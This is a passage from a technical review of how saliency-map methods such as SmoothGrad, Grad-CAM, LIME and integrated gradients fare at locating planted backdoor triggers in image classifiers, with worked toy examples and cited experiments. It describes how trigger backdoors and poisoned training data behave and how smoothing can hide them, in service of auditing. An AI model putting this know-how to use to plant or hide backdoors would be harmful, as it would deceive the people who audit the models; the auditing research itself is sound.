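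In general, which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the size of the changes made to the input. Yeh and colleagues prove that the raw gradient map minimises infidelity when single input values change by vanishingly small amounts. For Gaussian changes with standard deviation σ, SmoothGrad at noise level σ has the lowest infidelity, because of the straight-line fit described in the previous section. Much of the dispute about whether smoothing harms faithfulness comes from comparing results that assume different sizes of change.

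Yeh and colleagues tested the measures on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The change *I* was large, because it turned each image into a black picture with some noise added. The table gives averages over 50 images.

| Map | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| Raw gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 |
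| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Map that minimises infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Smoothing improved both measures at once, which is the strongest evidence against a simple trade-off. But the most faithful map in the table is less stable than either smoothed map. The contrast is sharper on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where the changes removed square patches of the image. The map that minimised infidelity had the lowest infidelity there, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Smoothing the gradient map roughly halved its max-sensitivity, from 1.16 to 0.59, but barely changed its infidelity, from 0.25 to 0.24.

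The benefit also depends on the amount of smoothing. On MNIST, Yeh and colleagues increased the radius of the neighbourhood they averaged over from 0.1 to 2.0. Max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. Their noise was uniform instead of Gaussian, so the radius is not the same as σ, but we would expect infidelity to follow a U shape with either. A little averaging removes fluctuations that carry no information about larger changes, but too much moves the map towards a constant.

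Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. Each test image had a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption, then asked 16 people to work out from a map which half the network had used. People were right 47 per cent of the time with raw gradients, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad, 53 per cent with integrated gradients and 88 per cent with the map that minimised infidelity. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Each person saw two maps of each kind, giving 32 answers per method, so SmoothGrad beat raw gradients by only one answer.

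SmoothGrad had cut infidelity in this experiment from 0.55 to 0.38, but people still did no better than chance. A lower infidelity score doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the feature that mattered. The map that did so well also had an advantage, because Yeh and colleagues defined its changes as removing the left or the right half. An auditor searching for an unknown sticker doesn't know in advance that it is in one of two places.

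### When smoothing provably helps

Yeh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when smoothing lowers infidelity. It compares the smoothed map with the raw maps of the noisy copies:

INFD(smoothed map) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the raw maps

C₂ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the raw maps err in different directions, so that their errors cancel. C₁ compares variation in the model with variation in its explanation. Its numerator is the average squared difference between the effect of a change I on a noisy copy of the input and the effect of the same change on the original. Its denominator is the average squared error when a noisy copy's map is used to predict the effect on the original. C₁ is small when the model responds almost the same way throughout the neighbourhood but its maps fluctuate.

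The theorem's printed condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), is too loose. The denominator 1 − 2√C₁ is zero at C₁ = 1/4 and negative above that, which would require a squared error to be less than a negative number. The bound is therefore informative only when C₁ is below 1/4. To guarantee an improvement on the average raw map, C₂ must also be less than 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 when C₁ = 0.04, for example.

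A backdoor can easily break this condition, because the model's response may vary sharply between noisy copies of an input. Consider the toy trigger of 27 values, which adds 10 to the output and survives the recommended noise in about one copy in 100. Suppose an attribution method correctly computes, for every input, how much removing the trigger would lower the output. This is 10 for the original input, 10 for about one noisy copy in 100 and zero for the rest. The explanation varies exactly as much as the model's response, so C₁ = 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Averaging over the noisy copies would replace the correct score of 10 with about 0.1 and raise the infidelity for removing the trigger from 0 to about 98.

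Raw gradients usually fluctuate much more than that, so they meet the condition more often. Smoothing may also improve on a raw map that misses a saturated trigger entirely. The definition takes C₁ as the largest value over all inputs, but the proof works one input at a time, so the bound can hold for clean photographs and fail for triggered ones in the same model.

### Proofs of a trade-off

Two later papers argue that making explanations more stable can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's stability depends on the stability of the model it explains, so a robust model already has stable explanations. Blurring other models with a kernel (a weighting over nearby inputs, such as SmoothGrad's Gaussian) makes their explanations strictly more stable. Tan and Tian prove that for SmoothGrad this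 can also make the explanations less faithful, and they support the result with tests of six explanation methods on four types of network.

The trade-off they describe is possible, but it need not appear at every noise level or for every input. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of how researchers define the quality of explanations, notes that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. It also cites Yeh and colleagues' theorem as evidence that stability and faithfulness need not conflict.

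Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, put numbers on both sides. By stability they mean something new: how little a map changes when the training data change. In essence, they replace one training example with another, train again and ask how different the map of the same test image becomes. Their upper bound on that difference shrinks as SmoothGrad's noise level σ grows, though no faster than 1/σ. For faithfulness, they prove that the distance between the smoothed map and the raw map is at most

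Λ × σ × √m

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the size of the network's weights. For a colour image 224 pixels square, √m is about 390.

Both results are upper bounds, so neither measures the actual trade-off, and a growing bound on the error does not prove that the error grows. The bound on the distance also requires a network whose slope changes gradually. In an ordinary ReLU network, an input can lie so close to a kink that about half its noisy copies land on the other side, however small σ is. The smoothed slope then differs from the raw one by about half the jump, so no bound proportional to σ can hold for every input. A sharp backdoor in a smoother network causes a milder version of this problem by making Λ very large.

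For a model with bounded output, every score in the smoothed map tends to zero as σ grows. Any two maps therefore become alike as both approach the same blank map, which is the constant explanation of Yeh and colleagues. This accounts for part of the improvement in the stability bound, but it doesn't make the maps more useful.

Some of Ye and Farnia's experiments avoid this problem by using measures that ignore the overall scale. They trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in the two networks' maps of each test image. The overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) averaged 6 per cent for raw gradients and 12 per cent for SmoothGrad at a noise level of 15 per cent, so even the smoothed maps disagreed about most of their top pixels. The distance between smoothed and raw maps grew steadily with σ on both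 ImageNet and CIFAR-10, as the bound suggests.

In a footnote, Ye and Farnia define "fidelity" narrowly as closeness to the unsmoothed map, so the raw gradient is perfect by definition. That suits someone who wants to know how the output responds to a tiny change. But SmoothGrad would count as less faithful than the raw gradient even in the toy case where the raw map gives a saturated trigger a score of zero and the smoothed map reveals it.

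Ye and Farnia advise matching σ to the purpose. Someone using a network to discover facts about the world, such as which part of a retinal photograph relates to anaemia, wants a map that does not depend on the particular training run, while someone debugging a network needs a map that is faithful to that network. Searching for a backdoor is a form of debugging. Stability against changes in the training data is undesirable in that search, because the auditor wants the map to change if an attacker has poisoned a few training images.

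### How much detail smoothing removes

Mehrpanah and colleagues, who trace the grain in raw maps to sharp transitions in the network, also propose a way to measure what smoothing takes away. Their explanation gap is the squared distance between the gradient of the original model and the gradient of the smoother substitute that a method in effect explains, added up over the data:

Gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

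where f̃ is the substitute. For many methods nobody has an explicit formula for the substitute, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap indirectly. They split each map into waves of coarser and finer detail across the picture and calculate the average frequency, weighted by the power of each wave. This is the map's expected frequency, and grainy maps have a high one. The estimated gap is the difference in expected frequency between the raw map and the map under test.

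They trained small convolutional networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With ordinary ReLUs, the raw map had an expected frequency of 0.390 in their scaled units, and SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. In a network trained from the start with rounded ReLUs, the raw map had an expected frequency of 0.202, and the gap between the raw and smoothed maps was only 0.005. The rounded network's raw map was therefore simpler than the ordinary network's smoothed map.

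The gap reliably shows that a method has removed detail, but not which detail. Expected frequency stays the same when the whole map shifts or rotates, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage but which is a serious weakness for an audit. If a method moved the bright patch from the yellow square to some hay of the same size and shape, the estimated gap could be close to zero, even though the map would now point to the wrong cause. The measure also gives the raw map a perfect score by construction, as Ye and Farnia's does.

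### Evidence that the detail is dispensable

The best counterevidence comes from *Saliency Strikes Back*, in which Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) removed fine detail from gradient maps and found that the maps' faithfulness scores rose. Their method, FORGrad, blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels by deleting every frequency above a cut-off. It can be combined with SmoothGrad.

Their main score combines two tests. In the deletion test, they remove pixels in order of attribution score, highest first, and track the probability of the predicted class. In the insertion test, they add pixels to an empty image in the same order. A good map makes the probability fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so the score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. On a ResNet-50, FORGrad raised this score from 0.18 to 0.28 for raw gradients,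 from 0.24 to 0.31 for integrated gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad.

Muzellec and colleagues also traced some of the grain to max-pooling layers, which many image networks contain. These layers pass on only the largest value in each small block of cells. The derivative then goes entirely to the cell with that value, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Fine detail jumped at these layers even in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. Such grain comes from the architecture, so it cannot be evidence of anything the network learned. It may still accurately show what a tiny change would do, but it is a poor guide to larger changes, because another cell in the block can soon become the largest.

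This gives limited support for smoothing in an audit. Muzellec and colleagues chose each cut-off to maximise the average insertion and deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, then reported results on a separate 1,280. The gain held on the new photographs, but it was measured with the same score they had tuned for. A second faithfulness measure, μFidelity, checks whether the scores of random groups of pixels match the drop in output when those pixels are removed. It barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for raw gradients and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad. Muzellec and colleagues reply that μFidelity favours fine detail, since grainier random maps score higher on it. If so, different kinds of map do well on the two measures, and we can't use either to settle whether fine detail matters.

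The insertion and deletion tests also involve large changes, because they add or remove pixels until the whole image is restored or gone. The earlier calculation with infidelity suggests that smoother maps should do well under such changes. FORGrad's results fit that expectation and do not contradict Ye and Farnia, who in effect ask about very small changes.

The chosen cut-offs were often severe. For one gradient-based method, the best setting removed all detail with a wavelength shorter than about 22 pixels. Maps that coarse can still show which object in a photograph mattered, but a 3-by-3-pixel trigger would at best become part of a much larger blob.

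### Training a smoother model

Tan and Tian prove that a robust model has stable maps, so it may be better to change the training than to blur the maps afterwards. The results for rounded ReLUs also suggest this, as does an experiment by Yeh and colleagues with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. On MNIST, the infidelity of the gradient map was 2.42 for an ordinary network and 0.36 for an adversarially trained one. Applying SmoothGrad to the adversarially trained network lowered it only to 0.35. Infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so some of the difference between the two networks may arise because the adversarially trained network's outputs vary less overall.

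The most recent test had more mixed results. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared three versions of each network: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus a small Gaussian blur after the first block of layers. The blur is part of the model, so a raw gradient map explains the model that makes the predictions rather than a substitute.

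Adversarial training made the maps more stable when the input got noisier, and the internal blur helped further. But adversarial training made the maps less stable by another measure, which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's outputs. The blur recovered some of that stability, though on all three datasets the ordinary network's gradient maps remained the most stable by this measure. Faithfulness mostly didn't decline. Bhusal and colleagues measured it with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the removed pixels so that the gaps don't distort the network's output. On Imagenette, the ROAD score for gradient maps was 0.13 with ordinary or adversarial training and 0.19 with the blur. For integrated gradients on pictures of clothing, the score fell from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.28 with the blur.

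The networks with better maps were less accurate, by more than most customers would accept. On Imagenette, the ordinary network labelled 96.3 per cent of images correctly, the adversarially trained one 70.8 per cent and the one with the blur 66.6 per cent.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps. On a scale of 1 to 5, average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 for the ordinary network to 3.14 for the blurred one, and 58 per cent chose the blurred network's maps as the easiest to understand. These ratings show that people prefer such maps, but don't show whether people can learn the right thing from them. In the bird and frog experiment, where the questions had correct answers, people who were shown SmoothGrad maps performed at chance.

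Retraining is also of limited use to an auditor. A company that trains its own network can choose a smoother one, whose raw maps will need less averaging. But a customer who suspects that a supplier planted a backdoor has to explain the network the supplier delivered. Retraining it would produce a different network, whose maps may no longer show what the original network did.

### Whether an average score can register a lost trigger

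Nearly all the faithfulness scores in this dispute are averages over ordinary images: 50 for Yeh and colleagues, 1,000 for Mehrpanah and colleagues and for Bhusal and colleagues, and 1,280 for Muzellec and colleagues. None of these networks had a planted backdoor, so the scores could not have revealed a loss of faithfulness on triggered inputs. That leaves the question of whether the same procedure would detect such a loss in a network that did have a backdoor.

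Suppose triggers appear in one test image in 3,000, the rate at which Casper and colleagues poisoned their training data. A random sample of 1,280 images would then contain no triggered image about 65 per cent of the time. If it contained one, that image could lower the average insertion and deletion score by at most 0.0016, because the score lies between −1 and 1 and a single image can lose no more than 2. FORGrad improved the score for raw gradients by 0.10, more than 60 times as much, so a method could fail completely on the triggered image and still look like a clear success.

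Tuning the cut-off or noise level for the best average score makes this worse, because the choice then depends almost entirely on ordinary images. The setting that shows harvesters most clearly may be far too coarse to show a small sticker, or noisy enough to disable the backdoor.

Some selection rules exclude triggered images altogether. Bhusal and colleagues averaged only over images that all three versions of the network classified correctly, which is a sensible way to compare maps of the same correct decision. But a working backdoor makes the network give the wrong label, so this rule would remove every image on which the backdoor had worked.

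Measures based on squared errors or maximum changes register rare failures somewhat better, because one very large value can dominate an average. Infidelity has no upper limit, and an error of 98 on one image in 1,280 would add about 0.08 to the mean. That would be noticeable in ImageNet scores of around 0.25, but not in CIFAR-10 scores of around 16. Detecting the failure would also require a triggered image in the sample and a change I that disturbs the trigger, and removing random squares from a photograph will often miss a small sticker.

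A more direct remedy is to score triggered and clean images separately. Deletion tests work well on a triggered photograph when they check whether removing the highest-scoring pixels makes the label "tench" disappear. An auditor who already has such a photograph can run this test on the raw map and on maps at several noise levels, then keep the map that requires the fewest pixels to be deleted before the label disappears. To compare methods in general, researchers need many triggered images from planted backdoors.

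## Coarse maps, averages along a path and combined explainers

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, which can stop a backdoor from activating. Grad-CAM pools positions inside the network and leaves the input unchanged, so the model still responds to the whole trigger. The map mainly loses information about where the trigger is.

### Grad-CAM's grid

For an image 224 pixels square, the last feature maps of a ResNet-50 have 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM therefore produces 49 scores, each standing for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A trigger of 20 by 20 pixels covers 0.8 per cent of the image and at most 39 per cent of one cell. If an attacker places it at random, it fits inside a single cell about one time in five. About three times in ten it lies across four cells, and when centred on their shared corner it covers less than 10 per cent of each.

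These percentages describe area, not strength. A small trigger can still produce the brightest cell in the grid, because each cell's value comes from a learned detector. But the usual bilinear enlargement turns one bright cell into a blurred patch up to 64 pixels wide, with about ten times the trigger's area. An auditor can see roughly where to look, but can't tell whether the sticker or the hay around it mattered. On a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM removes far more detail than SmoothGrad, as measured by Mehrpanah and colleagues' explanation gap (0.130 against 0.017).

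Grad-CAM also averages the derivatives over all positions, which can move the highlight to the wrong place. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes multiplying each cell by its own derivative instead. Suppose a feature map detects yellow, with a value of 1 over the yellow square in the corner and 2 over some hay. Suppose the "tench" score depends on yellow only in that corner, so the derivative is 49 in the square's cell and zero in the other 48. The average derivative is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the square 1 and the hay 2, while HiResCAM gives the square 49 and the hay zero.

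This cannot happen at the last layer of a standard ResNet. These networks average each feature map over all positions before a single final layer, so the derivative is the same in every cell. Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods then give identical maps, which leaves the coarse grid as the only problem. Averaging the derivative matters in networks that treat positions differently, and for those networks HiResCAM is guaranteed to reflect the class score only if they end in one fully connected layer.

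Draelos and Carin also showed crowd workers pairs of maps for 250 image-class combinations, from a ResNet variant modified so that the two methods differ. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the named object. This tendency to spread over the object is a fault when the label depends on a sticker.

### Patches and windows

LIME and occlusion change the input by covering parts of it. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) explains that LIME's default software groups pixels into patches by colour and position. A bright yellow square will probably get its own patch, but a faint or patterned trigger may share a patch with the background or be split across several.

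Sharing a patch with other pixels lowers a trigger's score little, because greying out the patch still removes the whole trigger. Splitting the trigger across patches lowers it more. Suppose the trigger raises the output by 10 and works only if all k patches it covers are visible. LIME shows each patch in about half its samples, and greying one out changes the output only when the other k − 1 are visible. Ignoring LIME's distance weights, each patch then scores 10/2^(k−1), which is 10 for one patch, 5 for two and 1.25 for four. The scores are the same if any single piece can fire the backdoor, because greying out a piece then changes the output only when the others are hidden.

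In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on a shortcut that resembles a backdoor but that nobody planted. Many scanned pages in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes specific to one type of document, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues explained a ResNet-50's predictions for 60 pages, using either ordinary image patches or boxes drawn around the text. With text boxes, the code was the top-ranked region on 15 pages. With ordinary patches, the code ranked in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39.

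The comparison is biased towards the text boxes, because it uses the 15 pages on which the boxes had ranked the code first. Telnoff and colleagues blame patches that merge the code with the background. By the calculation above, a more likely cause is patches that split the code, along with the random error of fitting many patches at once. Smaller patches don't solve the problem. When Telnoff and colleagues added a fine grid of 30 by 10 cells to the text boxes, the average rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.62, compared with 0.93 for the boxes alone.

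Occlusion windows have a similar problem with size. *SAM* tested a picture containing a tennis ball 84 pixels across and found that windows of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps, because none covered enough of the ball to change the score much. When the window was much larger than the ball, the map exaggerated the ball's area. For a 20-by-20 trigger, a window 5 pixels wide covers 6 per cent of the trigger at a time, and a robust backdoor would still fire. A window 35 pixels wide covers the whole trigger at 256 positions and at least part of it at 2,916, so the bright region could be up to seven times the size of the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's size needs to try several windows.

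### Integrated gradients and steep responses

Integrated gradients average along a path rather than over neighbouring pixels, and the maps stay grainy, with an explanation gap of only 0.010 on the ResNet-50. Unlike the raw gradient, they also register a saturated trigger. If the trigger raises the output by 10 and the reference does not activate the backdoor, completeness requires the map's total to include that 10.

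This guarantee holds for the exact integral, but software adds up the gradient at a limited number of points. The earlier toy ramp rises by 10 over a width of 0.01, so its slope is 1000. If the trigger value moves from 0 to 1 along the path in 50 equal steps, the points are 0.02 apart. About half the time, the ramp falls between two points and the trigger scores zero. Otherwise, one point lands on the ramp and contributes 1000/50 = 20, twice the correct value. With 20 steps, the sum misses the ramp 80 per cent of the time and otherwise gives 50.

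Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 per cent of the actual difference in output. They advise developers to compare the two and add steps if they disagree. This completeness check reveals both errors in the example, since the output rises by 10 and the scores add up to 0 or 20. We would need about 2,000 steps to guarantee 5 per cent accuracy wherever the ramp lies.

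*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness gap equals the numerical error in the total. Errors in individual scores can still cancel in that total. If two separate features each have a ramp like this one, then about half the time a 50-step sum misses one and doubles the other, leaving the total correct but both scores wrong. Repeating the calculation with many more steps and comparing the scores one by one would reveal these errors.

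The number of steps needed varies widely between models. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an error bound that grows with how fast the gradient changes along the path and is inversely proportional to the number of steps. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides the output among pathways through a network, the completeness error was below 1 per cent with few steps and negligible by 64. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed about 500 steps for three families of language models and chose 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen. An audit should therefore check completeness on the triggered input, since a setting that works for clean inputs may be too coarse for a backdoor that makes the output change steeply.

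Extra steps are most useful where the output jumps. In the toy example, the model's outputs at the original 50 points rise by 10 between two neighbours, or across three if one lands on the ramp, so the jump is visible even when every gradient is zero. Placing another 50 points in that gap puts about 25 on the ramp and gives the right score. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) found that unequal steps reached a given completeness tolerance with fewer gradient evaluations. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates its steps where the output changes, but reports that this made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients. The two results are compatible if the responses in the second paper's tests were much less steep than a backdoor's can be.

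### Averaging over reference inputs

Integrated gradients multiply each pixel's average slope by the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so a pixel that equals the reference always scores zero. With a black reference, a black sticker is invisible in the map. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) avoids this with expected gradients, which average the maps from many references drawn from a dataset. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the model's average output on the references.

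If the dataset is poisoned, some references contain the trigger. When the trigger is in the same place in the reference as in the input, its pixels do not change between the two and score zero. If this happens in a fraction r of the references, the trigger's score falls from 10 to 10 × (1 − r). The drop is negligible when one image in 3,000 is poisoned, but choosing references by label can make it much larger. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, with up to 1,300 in each class, so that poisoning rate would add about 430 triggered images to the genuine pictures of tench. About a quarter of the references labelled "tench" would then contain the trigger. If the trigger is somewhere else in the reference, the map may also show a negative score at that place.

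*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises expected gradients for counting every reference equally, and instead weights the references to suit the input. An auditor can apply a simple version of this by running the model on every reference and discarding those that receive the suspicious label.

Random sampling adds the risk of missing the toy ramp. Expected gradients is commonly computed by picking a random reference and a random point on its path for each sample. With 200 samples, the number used in the 2019 paper's ImageNet examples, two land on the ramp on average, but in 13 per cent of runs none do. Two hundred evenly spaced steps along a single path would always put two on the ramp and give the correct score.

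The references can also be too close to the input. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) takes them from the straight line between a starting reference and the input. The scores then add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, whereas the usual total subtracts the output at the starting reference. If a backdoor switches on a fifth of the way along and adds 10 to the output, it raises the average by 8, so only 2 of the 10 remains in the map.

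### Triggers whose parts act together

Completeness does not ensure that every part of a trigger gets credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley value credits half to each feature. The table applies the same reasoning to a backdoor that adds 10 and has two patches, A and B, where B reaches its threshold later along the path.

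| Method | Both patches needed | Either patch is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one patch at a time | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 0 |
| Integrated gradients | A 0, B 10 | A 10, B 0 |
| Shapley value | A 5, B 5 | A 5, B 5 |

In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) built backdoors of this kind into image classifiers, using two patches that each covered 0.45 or 0.9 per cent of the picture. One patch alone produced the attacker's label 2 to 3 per cent of the time, but both together produced it 97 to 99 per cent of the time. They argue that integrated gradients treat pixels too independently to explain such a trigger.

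Their method, Xplain, changes the images along the path by adding noise in proportion to each pixel's brightness and adding the reference again at every step. It also scores how strongly the most important pixel is related to the others. In the examples they show, Xplain marked both patches, while ordinary integrated gradients marked one and had difficulty marking the other, as expected from the table. They also report that only Xplain was unaffected when one patch appeared without the other.

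This is weak evidence that the method works in general. Kumari and colleagues compared the maps of triggered images by eye and gave no localisation score. Xplain mostly did better than the alternatives in their numerical tests, but those tests used insertion, deletion and similar scores, which don't measure whether a map found the trigger. With one trigger, integrated gradients also highlighted it well. Kumari and colleagues fault that map for neglecting the rest of the picture, but an auditor looking for the trigger may prefer it. A map that marks a lone patch isn't necessarily wrong either, since the patch could raise the score for the attacker's label without changing the prediction.

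With a black reference, the path in Xplain's formula ends at an image about twice as bright as the original, with noise as large as the pixel values. Kumari and colleagues state that the scores add up to the change in output between the reference and this end point. This is false for a linear model with no constant term, where the scores add up to f(x) but the claimed total averages 2f(x). A completeness check would therefore not work as it does for integrated gradients.

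Once an auditor suspects two patches, four runs of the model can test the interaction directly:

f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither)

The result is 10 if the backdoor needs both patches, −10 if either is enough, and zero if their effects add up. The difficulty is finding the two candidate patches, and a map that marks only one does not help find the other.

### Combining several methods

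Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. One response is to average the maps. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proves that the average map has a smaller squared error than the average squared error of the individual maps. The follow-up, *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), uses the average map as a defence, because an attacker who distorts one method's map may leave the others intact.

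The proof compares the average map with a typical method, not with the best one. Suppose the correct map gives the trigger 10 and the hay 0. One method produces this map, and four others give the trigger 0 and the hay 10. The correct method has a squared error of 0 and each of the others has 200, so the mean error of the five methods is 160. The average map gives the trigger 2 and the hay 8, with an error of 128. This is lower than 160, consistent with the theorem, but the average map still scores the hay above the trigger.

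Averaging would work better if the four mistaken methods marked different places. The 2020 paper assumes all the methods are equally good estimators, which is doubtful for a backdoor because related methods can fail for the same reason. For example, a saturated trigger is missing from the raw gradient map and from any map that multiplies it by the input.

The scaling of the scores also affects whether the majority wins. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) notes that different methods produce scores on different scales, and it converts every map to the same normal distribution before averaging. *MESD* (2026) instead divides each map by the sum of its absolute scores. The next table compares four choices when one map marks only the 20-by-20 trigger and four maps mark an object elsewhere that fills a quarter of the image. Each marked region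 has a uniform score, and ranks within a region are random.

| Scaling before averaging | Trigger | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score set to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ranks converted to a normal distribution | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Scores sum to 1, shown per 10,000 pixels | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The lower two rows preserve the trigger because they give high scores to maps concentrated on a few pixels. They would also give high scores to a map with a few extreme pixels of grain, so they offer no general protection.

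Averaging can erase a feature when explanations disagree about its sign. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that score a feature v, v and −2v, which average to zero. Its own ensemble combines rankings and penalizes disagreement, so the feature stays in the map at a lower rank. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages explanations from different models and presents it as an advantage that a plain average penalizes conflicting signs. This approach is a poor fit for an audit, because a backdoor in one model should not appear in the explanations of the others.

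*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) replaces equal weights with weights chosen for each prediction to improve a stated measure of quality. On a triggered photograph, the measure could be a deletion test for the label "tench". In the example with five methods, the one that found the square would then receive most or all of the weight, even though the other four agree.

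## Tests of attribution methods on models with planted backdoors

The toy triggers show what averaging can do to a sharp response, but trained networks may behave differently. We can't test this with ordinary photographs, because we don't know which parts of them the network used. If the attribution map for a photograph of a harvester highlights the field, the map may be wrong, or the network may have used the field.

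A planted backdoor removes most of this uncertainty. The network labels a photograph correctly without the trigger and gives it the attacker's label with the trigger. The two images differ only in the trigger's pixels, so something in those pixels must have caused the change. The rest of the image can still matter, because some backdoors work only in a particular setting. For example, Casper and colleagues trained a network to label a wallet "orangutan" if it had a green star on it, but to ignore the star on other objects. A map that marks both the star and the wallet is then partly right, but it would score lower on a test that counts only the star's pixels as correct.

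### Drawing a box around the trigger

In 2020, Lin and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on 36 backdoored versions of three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. In half of the models, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide produced a single false label. The other half had eight false labels, each with a trigger of its own colour, shape or texture. The triggers appeared in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The methods, which did not include SmoothGrad, were the raw gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, feature ablation (which covers fixed blocks of pixels), guided backpropagation (which discards negative signals on the way back through the network) and a combination of guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM.

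For each of 100 test images, Lin and colleagues drew a rectangle around the map's most prominent region. Their first score, intersection over union, is the area that the rectangle and the trigger share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Their second, the recovering rate, is the share of images that get their correct label back when the pixels inside the rectangle are replaced with those of the clean photograph. A rectangle around the whole picture would recover almost every image, but its intersection over union with a 20-pixel trigger would be only 0.008.

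The table gives intersection over union for Grad-CAM with a single grey trigger in the corner. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score of a fixed 50-by-50-pixel rectangle that covers as much of the trigger as possible.

| Trigger width | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet | Fixed rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 40 pixels | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
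| 60 pixels | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and the fixed rectangle score almost the same, and both score much better as the trigger grows. Grad-CAM may therefore have drawn nearly the same box every time. That would fit its coarse grid, since enlarging the map to the size of the image turns one bright cell in the corner into a patch about 48 pixels wide.

Grad-CAM found the smallest trigger despite a low score, since replacing the pixels in its rectangles restored the correct label on every image. The raw gradient's rectangles fitted the same trigger slightly better, scoring 0.26, but replacing their pixels restored the correct label on only 56 per cent of the images. Grad-CAM's coarse map would have been more useful to an auditor who wanted to know roughly where to look.

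VGG-16 shows no such trend, and Grad-CAM's recovering rates on it were only 63, 13 and 24 per cent for the three trigger sizes. Lin and colleagues found that on VGG-16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM marked only a small region inside the trigger, which left enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. Even on ResNet-50, the trend disappeared when the trigger's position was random, with scores of 0.17, 0.63 and 0.40. The trigger's size relative to the grid therefore does not predict performance well on its own.

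Occlusion, by contrast, did worse as randomly placed triggers got larger. On ResNet-50, its recovering rate fell from 92 per cent for 20-pixel triggers to 32 per cent for 40 pixels and 15 per cent for 60. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the window moving in fixed steps, but a window much smaller than the trigger would have the same effect.

LIME had the best recovering rate on 22 of the 36 models, and Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME reveals the whole trigger, but its rectangles were often far too large. For triggers that differed in shape, LIME recovered at least 75 per cent of images on every model, with an intersection over union of only 0.13 to 0.18. If the rectangles contained the whole trigger, they were about six times its size. No method had the best intersection over union on every model, and the raw gradient was the best of the seven by this measure on four of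 the six AlexNet models with a single false label.

These results can't show whether smoothing hurts, because the scoring smooths every map, including the raw gradient map. Lin and colleagues drew the rectangle around all the edges found by the Canny edge detector, which applies a Gaussian blur to the map before tracing edges. Without the blur, noise in a raw gradient map could have produced edges all over the picture.

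An accurate map can also get a low recovering rate. In one AlexNet example, the rectangle covered nearly all of a small trigger, but the small part left outside still produced the attacker's label.

### Comparing the map with the trigger's outline

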